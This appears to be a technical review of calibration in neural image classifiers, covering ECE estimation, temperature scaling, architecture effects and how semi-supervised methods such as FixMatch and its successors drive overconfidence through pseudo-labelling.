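For absolute gaps in two-class problems, V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins, and a variant with a simpler fitted curve was slightly better than both. The estimators differed more clearly in the direction of their errors. Most of those that fit and evaluate on the same data were too high in 69 to 98% of trials, while the V-ECE variants were too high in 13 to 34%. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value for absolute gaps but 37% for squared gaps, where the size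 of each gap matters as well as its sign. The estimators that reuse the same data were better at ranking the models on a dataset by absolute error.

V-ECE's advantage was larger on full probability vectors, where it was the most accurate of five estimators. None of these tests used image classifiers, and many of the two-class models were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 1.2 points.

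### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Binned ECE still appears to be the standard, judging by researchers' impressions and a few examples rather than a count of published papers. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues call expected calibration error the most widely used calibration measure and describe 15 bins as common. The recent studies of language models and image segmentation discussed earlier also used binned ECE, with 10 to 50 bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest it remains popular partly because readers can see it directly in a reliability diagram.

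Some papers use the newer methods to check their binned results. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) adds a smoothed reliability diagram, with a bandwidth of 0.1, to its binned one and reports that the two mostly agree. Such checks require the confidence and outcome of every test prediction, so readers cannot run them on a paper that publishes only its ECE.

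## What supervised training does to calibration

The usual baseline for judging whether semi-supervised training harms calibration comes from Guo and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, on fully labelled images and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The table shows some of their results before and after temperature scaling. LeNet-5 is a small network designed in the 1990s, and the numbers in the other names are layer counts.

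| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| SVHN | ResNet-152 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |

On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 made far fewer mistakes than LeNet-5, but its ECE was more than three times as high. Sampling noise cannot explain the higher ECE, because by the earlier formula, a perfectly calibrated network with ResNet-110's accuracy would have an average ECE of at most about 1.4 points on 10,000 images.

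If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the ECE of such a network cannot exceed its error rate. ResNet-110's ECE was 74% of its error rate on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100, while ResNet-152's was 25% on ImageNet and 22% on SVHN. The very low ECE on SVHN is therefore largely due to the low error rate, as Guo and colleagues also note.

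### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one design choice at a time.

- They trained ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-100, with 64 filters in each layer. ECE grew substantially with depth.
- They fixed the depth at 14 layers and varied the number of filters per layer. ECE grew with width too.
- They added batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to keep their distribution stable during training, to a six-layer network. Accuracy improved slightly, but calibration got worse, whether the learning rate was high or low.
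- They varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a ResNet-110. Less weight decay meant higher ECE. Adding more kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

All four results are consistent with the trends of the time. Networks had become much larger, batch normalization was common, and the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones. But Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Each change also affected accuracy and how closely the network could fit its training images, so the experiments do not show which of these effects made calibration worse.

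### Why test loss can rise while test error falls

One proposed explanation for overconfidence is that the training loss keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss on an image from 0.010 to 0.001, and a larger network can raise its confidence further. The higher confidence carries over to test images, where the network still makes mistakes.

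Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 overfitted to cross-entropy loss without overfitting in its choice of class. When they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test error and test loss both dropped immediately. The test loss then rose again, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

A simplified two-class example shows how this is possible. The accuracies in the table match those error rates, but the confidences are invented and are the same for every image.

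| | Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Later | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The later network makes fewer mistakes but has the higher loss, because on each mistake it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the earlier network. If temperature scaling lowers each network's confidence to match its accuracy, the later network has the lower loss.

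Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, turn this into a rule for when to stop training. They split the cross-entropy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 into its calibration and refinement parts and found that the two reach their minima at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimizes neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, which gave a lower final test loss across various architectures and types of data. Guo and colleagues described the network as gaining accuracy while its probabilities got worse, and this later result suggests that much of the lost calibration can be recovered.

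ECE on the training images is a poor predictor of ECE on test images. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked ECE throughout training in small networks on CIFAR-10. Training ECE rose at first and then fell towards zero, but test ECE did not always fall with it and sometimes got worse. With the Muon optimizer, training ECE was close to zero while test ECE stayed high.

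They explain the difference with the margin m, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. A simple version of their bound is

$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m}\big]$$

where K is the number of classes. If the network classifies an image correctly, the gap between its confidence and 1 is at most (K − 1)e^(−m). If it misclassifies the image, m is zero or negative, so e^(−m) is at least 1 and already exceeds the confidence. Training with cross-entropy makes the margins on training images large, which forces training ECE towards zero. Nothing does the same for misclassified test images. With 100 classes and a 27% error rate, the right-hand side is at least 26.7, so the bound says nothing useful about test ECE.

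Overfitting by large networks may not be the only cause of overconfidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which even simple regression models with fewer parameters than training examples are overconfident.

### How much temperature scaling removes

Temperature scaling reduced ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, a value that noise alone could produce. On ImageNet, the ECE after scaling was 1.9%, more than twice the noise limit of about 0.8 points for 25,000 images, so some real miscalibration probably remained. Log loss, which does not depend on bins, also fell, for example from 1.50 to 1.04 for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged, so this improvement came entirely from better probabilities.

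Clarté and colleagues choose the temperature at which mean confidence on the held-out images equals accuracy, instead of minimising cross-entropy. Only one temperature meets this condition, because mean confidence falls steadily as the temperature rises. The table compares the two methods on four of their networks, as a check on what minimising cross-entropy corrects.

| Dataset | Network | T from cross-entropy | T from mean confidence | ECE before | ECE after, cross-entropy | ECE after, mean confidence |
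|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-20 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 14% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

All the temperatures are above 1, so all four networks were overconfident. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 1.73 would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.85. The two methods give nearly the same temperature, which suggests that most of the original ECE was general overconfidence. Once mean confidence matches accuracy, any real error that remains must be overconfidence at some levels and underconfidence at others, which no single temperature can remove. VGG19 still had an ECE of about 5%.

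### Why one parameter beat more flexible corrections

Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset. Both include temperature scaling as a special case. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, and its ECE for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 was 1.32%, against 1.26% for temperature scaling, a difference well within the noise.

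Matrix scaling raised ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% and its test error from 27.8% to 38.8%. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, and only 5,000 held-out images were available to fit them. On ImageNet, where it would need about a million parameters, it failed to converge. Guo and colleagues conclude that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that temperature scaling beat all other methods on images, but its results include exceptions. Histogram binning reached an ECE of 0.6% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8% for temperature scaling. However, binning can change the predicted class, and on CIFAR-100 it raised the same architecture's test error to 34.8%.

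Later work supports the view that matrix scaling failed because it overfitted, but also shows that one parameter is not always enough. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, penalise large departures from temperature scaling, more strongly when held-out data are scarce. The table shows the change in log loss on CIFAR-100; negative values are improvements.

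| Network | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling, no penalty | Matrix scaling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | −0.134 | +8.204 | −0.273 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.361 | −0.608 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | −0.858 | +25.516 | −0.869 |

The extra parameters added only about 1% to the improvement for the two deep networks but doubled it for LeNet-5. A single temperature therefore removes nearly all of the correctable error in some networks but only half in others.

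### Theory of temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is not the ideal correction even in a simple case. Berta and colleagues consider two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different means and variances, and a logistic regression classifier with logit z. The logit of the correct probability is then az² + bz + c, but temperature scaling can only adjust b. When the variances are equal, the squared term disappears, but the offset c may still be needed.

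Mattei and Loureiro derive a condition that holds at the best temperature:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_T(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

The left side is the actual log loss on the held-out images. On the right, H is the entropy, the average loss expected if the network's probabilities were correct. An overconfident network has a higher loss than its probabilities imply, and raising the temperature closes the gap. Clarté and colleagues' method imposes a similar condition on accuracy, which helps explain why the temperatures agree so closely.

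Mattei and Loureiro also show that temperature scaling changes a prediction as little as possible for a given increase in uncertainty. The change is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using one set of probabilities when another is correct. For example, the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.36. The closest probabilities with an entropy of 0.90 are about 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, which a temperature of 2.7 produces. This result applies to each image separately. When predictions are averaged over many images, the predicted shares of the classes do not necessarily become more even as the temperature rises.

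These results don't explain why the method works so well on real networks. Mattei and Loureiro call that question "wide open" because the ideal correction is generally not linear in the logits.

Choosing the temperature requires labels. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) proves that adjusting the temperature of a two-class network can produce any average uncertainty between 0 and 0.5 without changing its error rate. Average confidence alone therefore cannot show how accurate a network is.

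Temperature scaling can work with a modest number of labels. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that in two-class problems the error in the fitted temperature shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of held-out examples, and estimates that temperature scaling needs about a twentieth of the data needed to measure ECE without a parametric model. For a calibrated network whose confidences are all 0.94, the formula gives the temperature a standard error of about 0.02 with 5,000 examples and 0.11 with 200. The paper also claims that rare errors make the temperature easier to estimate. This contradicts its own approximation for the information per example, ε log²(1/ε) at error rate ε, which shrinks towards zero as ε falls below about 0.14.

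### Newer architectures

The trend that Guo and colleagues found did not hold for all later models. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families. The best calibrated included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them with an architecture taken from language models, and MLP-Mixer, which also does without convolutions. One ViT had an error rate of 19.4% on ImageNet and an ECE of 1.0%, and a larger one had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%. Both ECEs are lower than ResNet-152's 1.9% after temperature scaling. As noted earlier, noise from the 100 bins used in the 2021 study could account for much of both ViT values.

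*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) found the same ordering with a kernel measure that needs no bins. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a ViT had a lower calibration error than a ResNet, even when the researchers made the images brighter or darker.

Part of the older pattern still held within model families. After temperature scaling, larger models usually had a higher ECE and a lower error rate than smaller ones in the same family. Longer pretraining had a similar effect. For one large ResNet, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to ECE. A ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.8 to 1.9% after temperature scaling whether it had trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they did not isolate its effect.

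In one comparison of the practical value of accuracy and calibration, a ResNet had an error rate 8 points lower than another ResNet but an ECE 0.9 points higher. For a user who could reject low-confidence predictions at a fixed cost, the more accurate network cost less overall unless the user rejected more than 70% of the predictions.

Some later networks are underconfident, unlike the overconfident networks of 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet. With 15 equal-mass bins, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for a ViT. Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated. The ViT's original ECE of 3.8% is also well above the values from 2021, so trained networks with the same architecture can differ in calibration.

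Hekler and colleagues did not test what caused the underconfidence, but they list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes. Label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to the others in the training targets, can have this effect. Minderer and colleagues trained the same network with different amounts of label smoothing and found that it lowered confidence. After temperature scaling, the version without label smoothing had the lowest ECE.

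Underconfidence can make a network's calibration look robust to new data. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, accuracy dropped relative to confidence in both newer and older models. This offset the three newer models' underconfidence, lowering their ECE by 2.2 to 3.7 points, but added to the older models' overconfidence, raising their ECE by 1.6 to 5.1 points. For the same reason, a temperature fitted on ordinary images can worsen calibration on other images. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 points on the most heavily corrupted images.

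Miscalibration also remains common when a network passes over a small dataset many times. Berta and colleagues note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that well-calibrated pretrained models tend to lose their calibration during fine-tuning. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, which had learned from unlabelled images, to detect diabetic eye disease. The resulting network had a high ECE, at 11.4% on the development dataset and 17.4% on an external one. Isotonic regression lowered these values to 7.2% and 14.2%, reductions of about 37% and 18%.

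## How pseudo-labelling and consistency training change confidence

Semi-supervised training takes its targets for unlabelled images from the network's own predictions. The form of the target largely determines how strongly training pushes confidence up. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, while a soft label keeps a probability for each class.

### One step of FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines pseudo-labelling with consistency training, and many later methods modify it. On the smaller datasets, each training step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. Each unlabelled image goes through the following steps.

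1. Make a weakly altered copy by shifting the image by up to 12.5% and, except on SVHN, flipping it half the time.
2. Compute the network's probabilities for this copy. If the largest is below the threshold τ, usually 0.95, ignore the image in this step.
3. Otherwise, take the predicted class as the pseudo-label.
4. Make a strongly altered copy, for example by rotating the image, changing its colours and blanking out a patch.
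5. Adjust the weights to raise the probability of the pseudo-label on the strong copy.

Write q for the probabilities on the weak copy of an unlabelled image u, and ŷ for its pseudo-label. With B labelled and μB unlabelled images, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p\big(y_b \mid \text{weak}(x_b)\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big[\max_k q_{b,k} \ge \tau\big]\,\log p\big(\hat y_b \mid \text{strong}(u_b)\big)$$

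The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The factor λ, usually 1, sets the weight of the unlabelled part. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the weak copy and 0.60 on the strong copy. The image then adds −log 0.60, or about 0.51, to the sum. If the probability on the weak copy had been 0.94, the image would have added nothing.

The pseudo-label is a fixed target, so the gradient comes only from the strong copy. But the same weights process both copies, so raising confidence on one will usually raise it on the other. The summed unlabelled loss is divided by the number of all unlabelled images, including the ignored ones, so it contributes little at first and more as confidence rises. Sohn and colleagues describe this as a natural curriculum.

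The method needs one copy to be altered more strongly than the other. When Sohn and colleagues altered both copies weakly on CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to random guessing. Training diverged early when they altered both strongly.

They also varied the threshold on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. The table shows the state at the end of training.

| Threshold | Unlabelled images kept | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
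|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

By the end of training, nearly every image passed the 0.95 threshold, so the threshold excluded images mainly earlier in training. Of the labels that passed, 3.5% were wrong, which is within the 5% that a calibrated network could produce at this threshold. The network may still have been overconfident, because its average confidence on these images could have been well above its 96.5% accuracy.

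### How FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch select images

A fixed threshold of 0.95 leaves most images unused early in training, especially in classes that are hard to learn. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own threshold. They count the unlabelled images that the network has assigned to class c with confidence above 0.95. Dividing this count by that of the class with the most such images gives a ratio β between 0 and 1, and the threshold is

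$$\tau(c) = 0.95 \times \frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}$$

In FlexMatch, if the leading class has 4,000 confident images and another has 2,000, the leading class keeps a threshold of 0.95 and the other gets 0.32. Early in training, FlexMatch instead divides each class's count by the number of images that have never passed 0.95, if that number is larger than the leading class's count. All thresholds start near zero as a result, so training uses almost every image, however uncertain its prediction.

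*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts its confidence threshold at 1/K for K classes and updates it as a running average of the network's confidence on unlabelled images. It lowers the threshold for classes to which the network gives less probability on average, and adds a term that encourages the network to use all the classes.

SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a weight. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, give full weight to images whose confidence c is at or above the running mean m. Below the mean, the weight falls along a bell curve whose width s is the running standard deviation:

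$$w(c) = \exp\left(-\frac{(c-m)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Before computing the weights, SoftMatch also adjusts the probabilities to favour classes that the network predicts less often.

The next table shows the weight that each method would give an image with confidence 0.6 in a simplified example. Early in training, the mean confidence is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Later, the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The weights exclude SoftMatch's adjustment for rare classes.

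| Method | Weight early | Weight later |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 0 | 0 |
| FlexMatch | 1 | 0 in the leading class, 1 in a class with a low count |
| FreeMatch | 1 | 0 in the most-predicted class |
| SoftMatch | 1 | 0.002 |

The three later methods all use more images than FixMatch early in training. With a threshold, using more images tends to mean using more wrong pseudo-labels. Chen and colleagues illustrate this on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, four of them labelled. FixMatch left out about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of the pseudo-labels FlexMatch used were wrong. SoftMatch used almost all the points and still had more accurate pseudo-labels than either.

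Results on images also vary. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured an error rate of 39.9% for FlexMatch and 46.4% for FixMatch. With 40 labels on SVHN, FlexMatch did worse, at 8.2% against 3.8%, possibly because the digits in SVHN are not equally common. FlexMatch treats a class with few confident predictions as hard to learn, but the class may just be rare.

Adaptive thresholds rely on calibration. Wang and colleagues say that a well-calibrated model's confidence shows how much it has learned, and they use confidence to set the threshold. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, from August 2026, gives the same rationale, that thresholds rise with confidence to suppress incorrect pseudo-labels. However, if a network becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, its confidence in wrong predictions rises along with the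 threshold, so those predictions can still pass it.

### The min-entropy argument

Mishra and colleagues propose an explanation for overconfidence in these methods. They divide the selected images into those whose weak and strong copies get the same predicted class and those whose copies get different classes. Leaving out the averaging factors, the unlabelled part of the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_U = \underbrace{-\sum_{\text{classes differ}} \log p(\hat y \mid \text{strong})}_{\text{cross-entropy with the pseudo-label}} \;\; \underbrace{-\sum_{\text{classes agree}} \log \max_k p_k(\text{strong})}_{\text{min-entropy}}$$

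When the pseudo-label is already the top class of the strong copy, the loss is the negative logarithm of the largest probability, which is the min-entropy of that copy's prediction. This loss can fall only if the network becomes more confident in the class it already predicts, whether or not that class is correct.

Ordinary entropy, also called Shannon entropy, is also lowest when the network is certain. The two differ in how strongly they push predictions that are still uncertain. With two classes, let p be the probability of the predicted class and z the amount by which its logit exceeds the other. Gradient descent raises the winning logit in proportion to

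$$\text{min-entropy: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{Shannon entropy: } z\,p(1-p), \quad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.6, the first expression is 0.40. In the second, z is 0.405, so its value is 0.405 × 0.24, or about 0.10.

| Confidence on the strong copy | Push from min-entropy | Push from Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
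| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that min-entropy reinforces early errors. Shannon entropy barely moves an uncertain prediction, which leaves time for the labelled images to correct it, while min-entropy immediately pushes it towards certainty. Above a confidence of about 0.78, however, Shannon entropy pushes harder. The argument therefore concerns the start of training, since minimising either loss eventually drives predictions to full certainty.

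In FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, after some iterations, the weakly and strongly augmented copies had the same predicted class for more than 80% of the selected images. The logits were also larger in magnitude than in a network trained only on the labelled images. For one class of STL-10, they ranged from about −7 to 10 in the supervised network and from about −10 to 15 in FreeMatch. The largest logits for incorrect classes rose from about 7.5 to nearly 12.5.

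Softmax depends on the differences between the logits of a single image, so a wider range of logits does not by itself prove higher confidence. But if all the differences grew in proportion to the range, by a factor of about 1.5, the confidence for the cat in the first softmax example would rise from 0.66 to about 0.77.

### How well the argument holds

FixMatch ignores images whose weak copy has a confidence below 0.95, so min-entropy can't turn the network's uncertainty about those images into a confident mistake. But the push acts on the strong copy, which has no threshold. If the network gives a clean photograph a confidence of 0.97 and a distorted version only 0.60, the push on the distorted version is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

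The objection is weaker for FlexMatch and FreeMatch, which start with low thresholds and so train on uncertain weak copies in the early period, when min-entropy has the strongest effect. Mishra and colleagues found that FixMatch had the highest ECE of the three on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, though one might expect it to have the lowest if this effect were the main cause of overconfidence. The methods also differ in accuracy and in how many images they use, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the effect is the main cause.

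Another difficulty is that 80% of the images may not supply 80% of the gradient. Suppose 80 images agree and have a strong-copy confidence of 0.95, while 20 disagree and give the pseudo-label a probability of 0.3. The first group contributes 80 × 0.05 = 4 to the gradient and the second contributes 20 × 0.7 = 14, so the disagreeing images dominate despite being a quarter as numerous. They also push the model towards certainty in the pseudo-label, but this can correct an error if the weak copy got the class right and the strong copy did not.

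The comparison with Shannon entropy also leaves out the more relevant one, with ordinary labels. Cross-entropy on a correctly classified labelled image gives exactly the same push, 1 − p. What changes is the treatment of mistakes. Take a group of two-class images that look alike to the network, which gives them all the same class with confidence p and is right on a share c of them. The average push on the winning logit is

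$$\text{true labels: } c(1-p) - (1-c)p = c - p \qquad\qquad \text{pseudo-labels: } 1-p$$

With true labels, the average push on confidence is zero when confidence equals accuracy. If accuracy c is 0.8 and confidence p is 0.9, the push is c − p = −0.1, which lowers confidence. With pseudo-labels the push is 1 − p = +0.1, and it stops only when confidence reaches 1. A large network can also become overconfident with true labels, but only by memorising the training examples whose labels contradict its predictions. Pseudo-labels match the network's own predictions, so it can become overconfident without memorising anything.

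This suggests that the missing correction matters more than the shape of the min-entropy gradient. Training otherwise identical networks with the two kinds of entropy would separate the explanations, but Mishra and colleagues did not do this. They acknowledge that their derivation does not fully apply to SimMatch, which uses soft labels, yet SimMatch had an ECE of 9.6% with 1,000 labels on CIFAR-100. Hard labels are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of miscalibration.

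### Confirmation bias

A network that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them, which researchers call confirmation bias. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) described an early version of this problem. If training gives too much weight to the network's own targets, the penalty for departing from them exceeds the penalty for misclassifying labelled images, and the network stops learning new information.

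Wang and colleagues motivated FreeMatch with a two-class model that shows how the loop affects a fixed threshold. Each image is a single number x, which in one version of the model follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The network predicts the class from the sign of x, which is the best possible rule and is right 84% of the time. Its probability for the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). Increasing β makes the network more confident without changing any prediction, and the probabilities are calibrated at β = 2.

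| β | Images above 0.95 | Accuracy on those images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (underconfident) | 3% | 99.8% |
| 2 (calibrated) | 33% | 98% |
| 5 (overconfident) | 72% | 92% |
| 10 (overconfident) | 86% | 89% |

Training on the accepted images increases β, and a higher β puts more images above the confidence threshold. The newly accepted images lie closer to the boundary, where more of the predictions are wrong. By β = 5, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels has fallen below the threshold of 0.95. On CIFAR-100, Rahman and colleagues found that more than 13% of the pseudo-labels in FixMatch and FlexMatch were wrong even late in training. FixMatch uses a fixed threshold of 0.95, so if its network were calibrated, at most about 5% of its pseudo-labels would be wrong.

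In real networks, some wrong pseudo-labels can still be corrected, because FixMatch recomputes them at every step and training on other images can shift the prediction. Correction becomes harder as confidence grows, because the logits must shift further to change the predicted class.

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the certainty of incorrect predictions rose sharply during training. They identified the incorrect predictions using the true labels, most of which were not used in training, and measured certainty as the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the prediction. With ten classes, this measure is 2.3 when every class has probability 0.1, 4.1 when the top class has 0.9 and the rest is spread evenly, and 6.1 when the top class has 0.99.

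The bias is worse when labels are scarce. In the same experiments, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4% with 4,000 labels and 52.4% with 500. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, a batch contains one labelled image on average. Requiring at least 16 labelled images per batch lowered the error rate to 35.1%.

FixMatch includes a fixed number of labelled images in each batch, but this gives it only limited protection. With 400 labels and the usual 2²⁰ training steps, each labelled image appears about 168,000 times. The network can fit such a small set almost perfectly, after which the labelled loss provides little further correction.

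Early errors seem to matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that pseudo-labels from another source helped more when added early, before the network had trained much on its own mistakes. Results from Sohn and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 CIFAR-10 labels, changing only the random seed, the error rate ranged from 5.5% to 13.3%. With one label per class, the choice of images mattered even more. Median accuracy was 78% when the labelled images were highly typical of their classes, while training on outliers gave 10%, the same as guessing.

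### Soft targets and sharpening

Some methods train the network to match a full set of probabilities instead of a single class. With two classes and cross-entropy, the push on a logit is the target probability minus the current one. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 for both copies of an image. The push is 0.4 with a hard label, whose target is 1, and zero with a soft label, whose target is 0.6. If the predictions for the two copies differ, the soft label moves the second prediction towards the first, which can raise or lower its confidence.

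Mean Teacher, the method of Tarvainen and Valpola, works in this way, though it uses squared differences instead of cross-entropy. It keeps two versions of the network. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights θ′ are a running average of the student's weights θ:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

In Mean Teacher, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, with decay rate α. α is 0.99 early in training, so that poor early weights quickly drop out of the average, and 0.999 later. For each image, training minimises the squared distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, which is zero whenever the two agree, at any level of confidence.

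Mean Teacher can still produce an overconfident network. Training on the labelled images raises confidence as usual, and consistency training can spread that confidence to similar unlabelled images. The consistency loss is also zero if the teacher and the student make the same mistake. But unlike a hard label, the consistency loss doesn't constantly push confidence up.

Sharpening restores some of that push. It raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

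$$\text{sharpen}(q)_k = \frac{q_k^{1/t}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/t}}$$

Sharpening is temperature scaling with a temperature t below 1, applied to the target during training. With t = 0.5, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are squared to 0.36 and 0.16, then rescaled to 0.69 and 0.31. For a copy with a confidence of 0.6, the target is therefore 0.09 higher, so training raises the confidence. As t approaches zero, the target becomes a hard label and the gap grows to 0.40.

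The effect accumulates because the network's higher confidence becomes the starting point for the next target. If the network matched each target exactly and nothing else changed, its confidence would rise from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998 in four rounds. Only a prediction of exactly 0.5 would stay the same. Sharpening therefore pushes confidence towards 1, as hard labels do, but more slowly when the network is uncertain.

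The methods combine these elements in different ways.

| Method | Target | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Teacher | Teacher's probabilities, unchanged | None |
| UDA | Weak copy's probabilities, sharpened | 0.8 |
| MixMatch | Average over several weak copies, sharpened | None |
| PAWS | Similarity to labelled images, sharpened | None |
| FixMatch | Weak copy's top class, as a hard label | 0.95 |

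Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) is similar to FixMatch. It trains on strongly altered copies and sharpens its targets with a temperature of 0.4. At its threshold of 0.8, sharpening raises the top probability of a two-class target to 0.97, which is almost a hard label. This may explain why Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sharpened and hard targets when they also used a threshold.

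PAWS classifies an unlabelled image by comparing it with a set of labelled ones instead of using an ordinary classification layer (Loh, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022, *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*). Each labelled image adds a weight of e^(s/τ) to its class, where s is the cosine similarity between the network's internal representations of the two images and τ is a temperature. If the set contains one cat with similarity 0.9 and one dog with similarity 0.8, and τ is 0.1, the weights are e⁹ and e⁸, so "cat" gets a probability of 0.73. Sharpening with t = 0.5 raises this to 0.88. PAWS does this for two altered copies of each image and uses each copy's sharpened probabilities as the target for the other.

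PAWS also rewards high entropy in the average prediction over a batch. This term stops the network from putting every image into one class, and it can do so without making any single prediction less certain. For example, if the network is certain that half the images are cats and certain that the other half are dogs, the average prediction is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy for two classes.

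Arazo and colleagues used soft pseudo-labels without sharpening, which gave the network too little guidance. They therefore needed to add a penalty on the entropy of each prediction and balance it with a second penalty that kept predictions spread evenly across the classes. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, their usual weights gave an error rate of 13.7%. When they made the entropy penalty five times as strong and cut the class-balance penalty to an eighth of its usual weight, the error rate rose to 84%.

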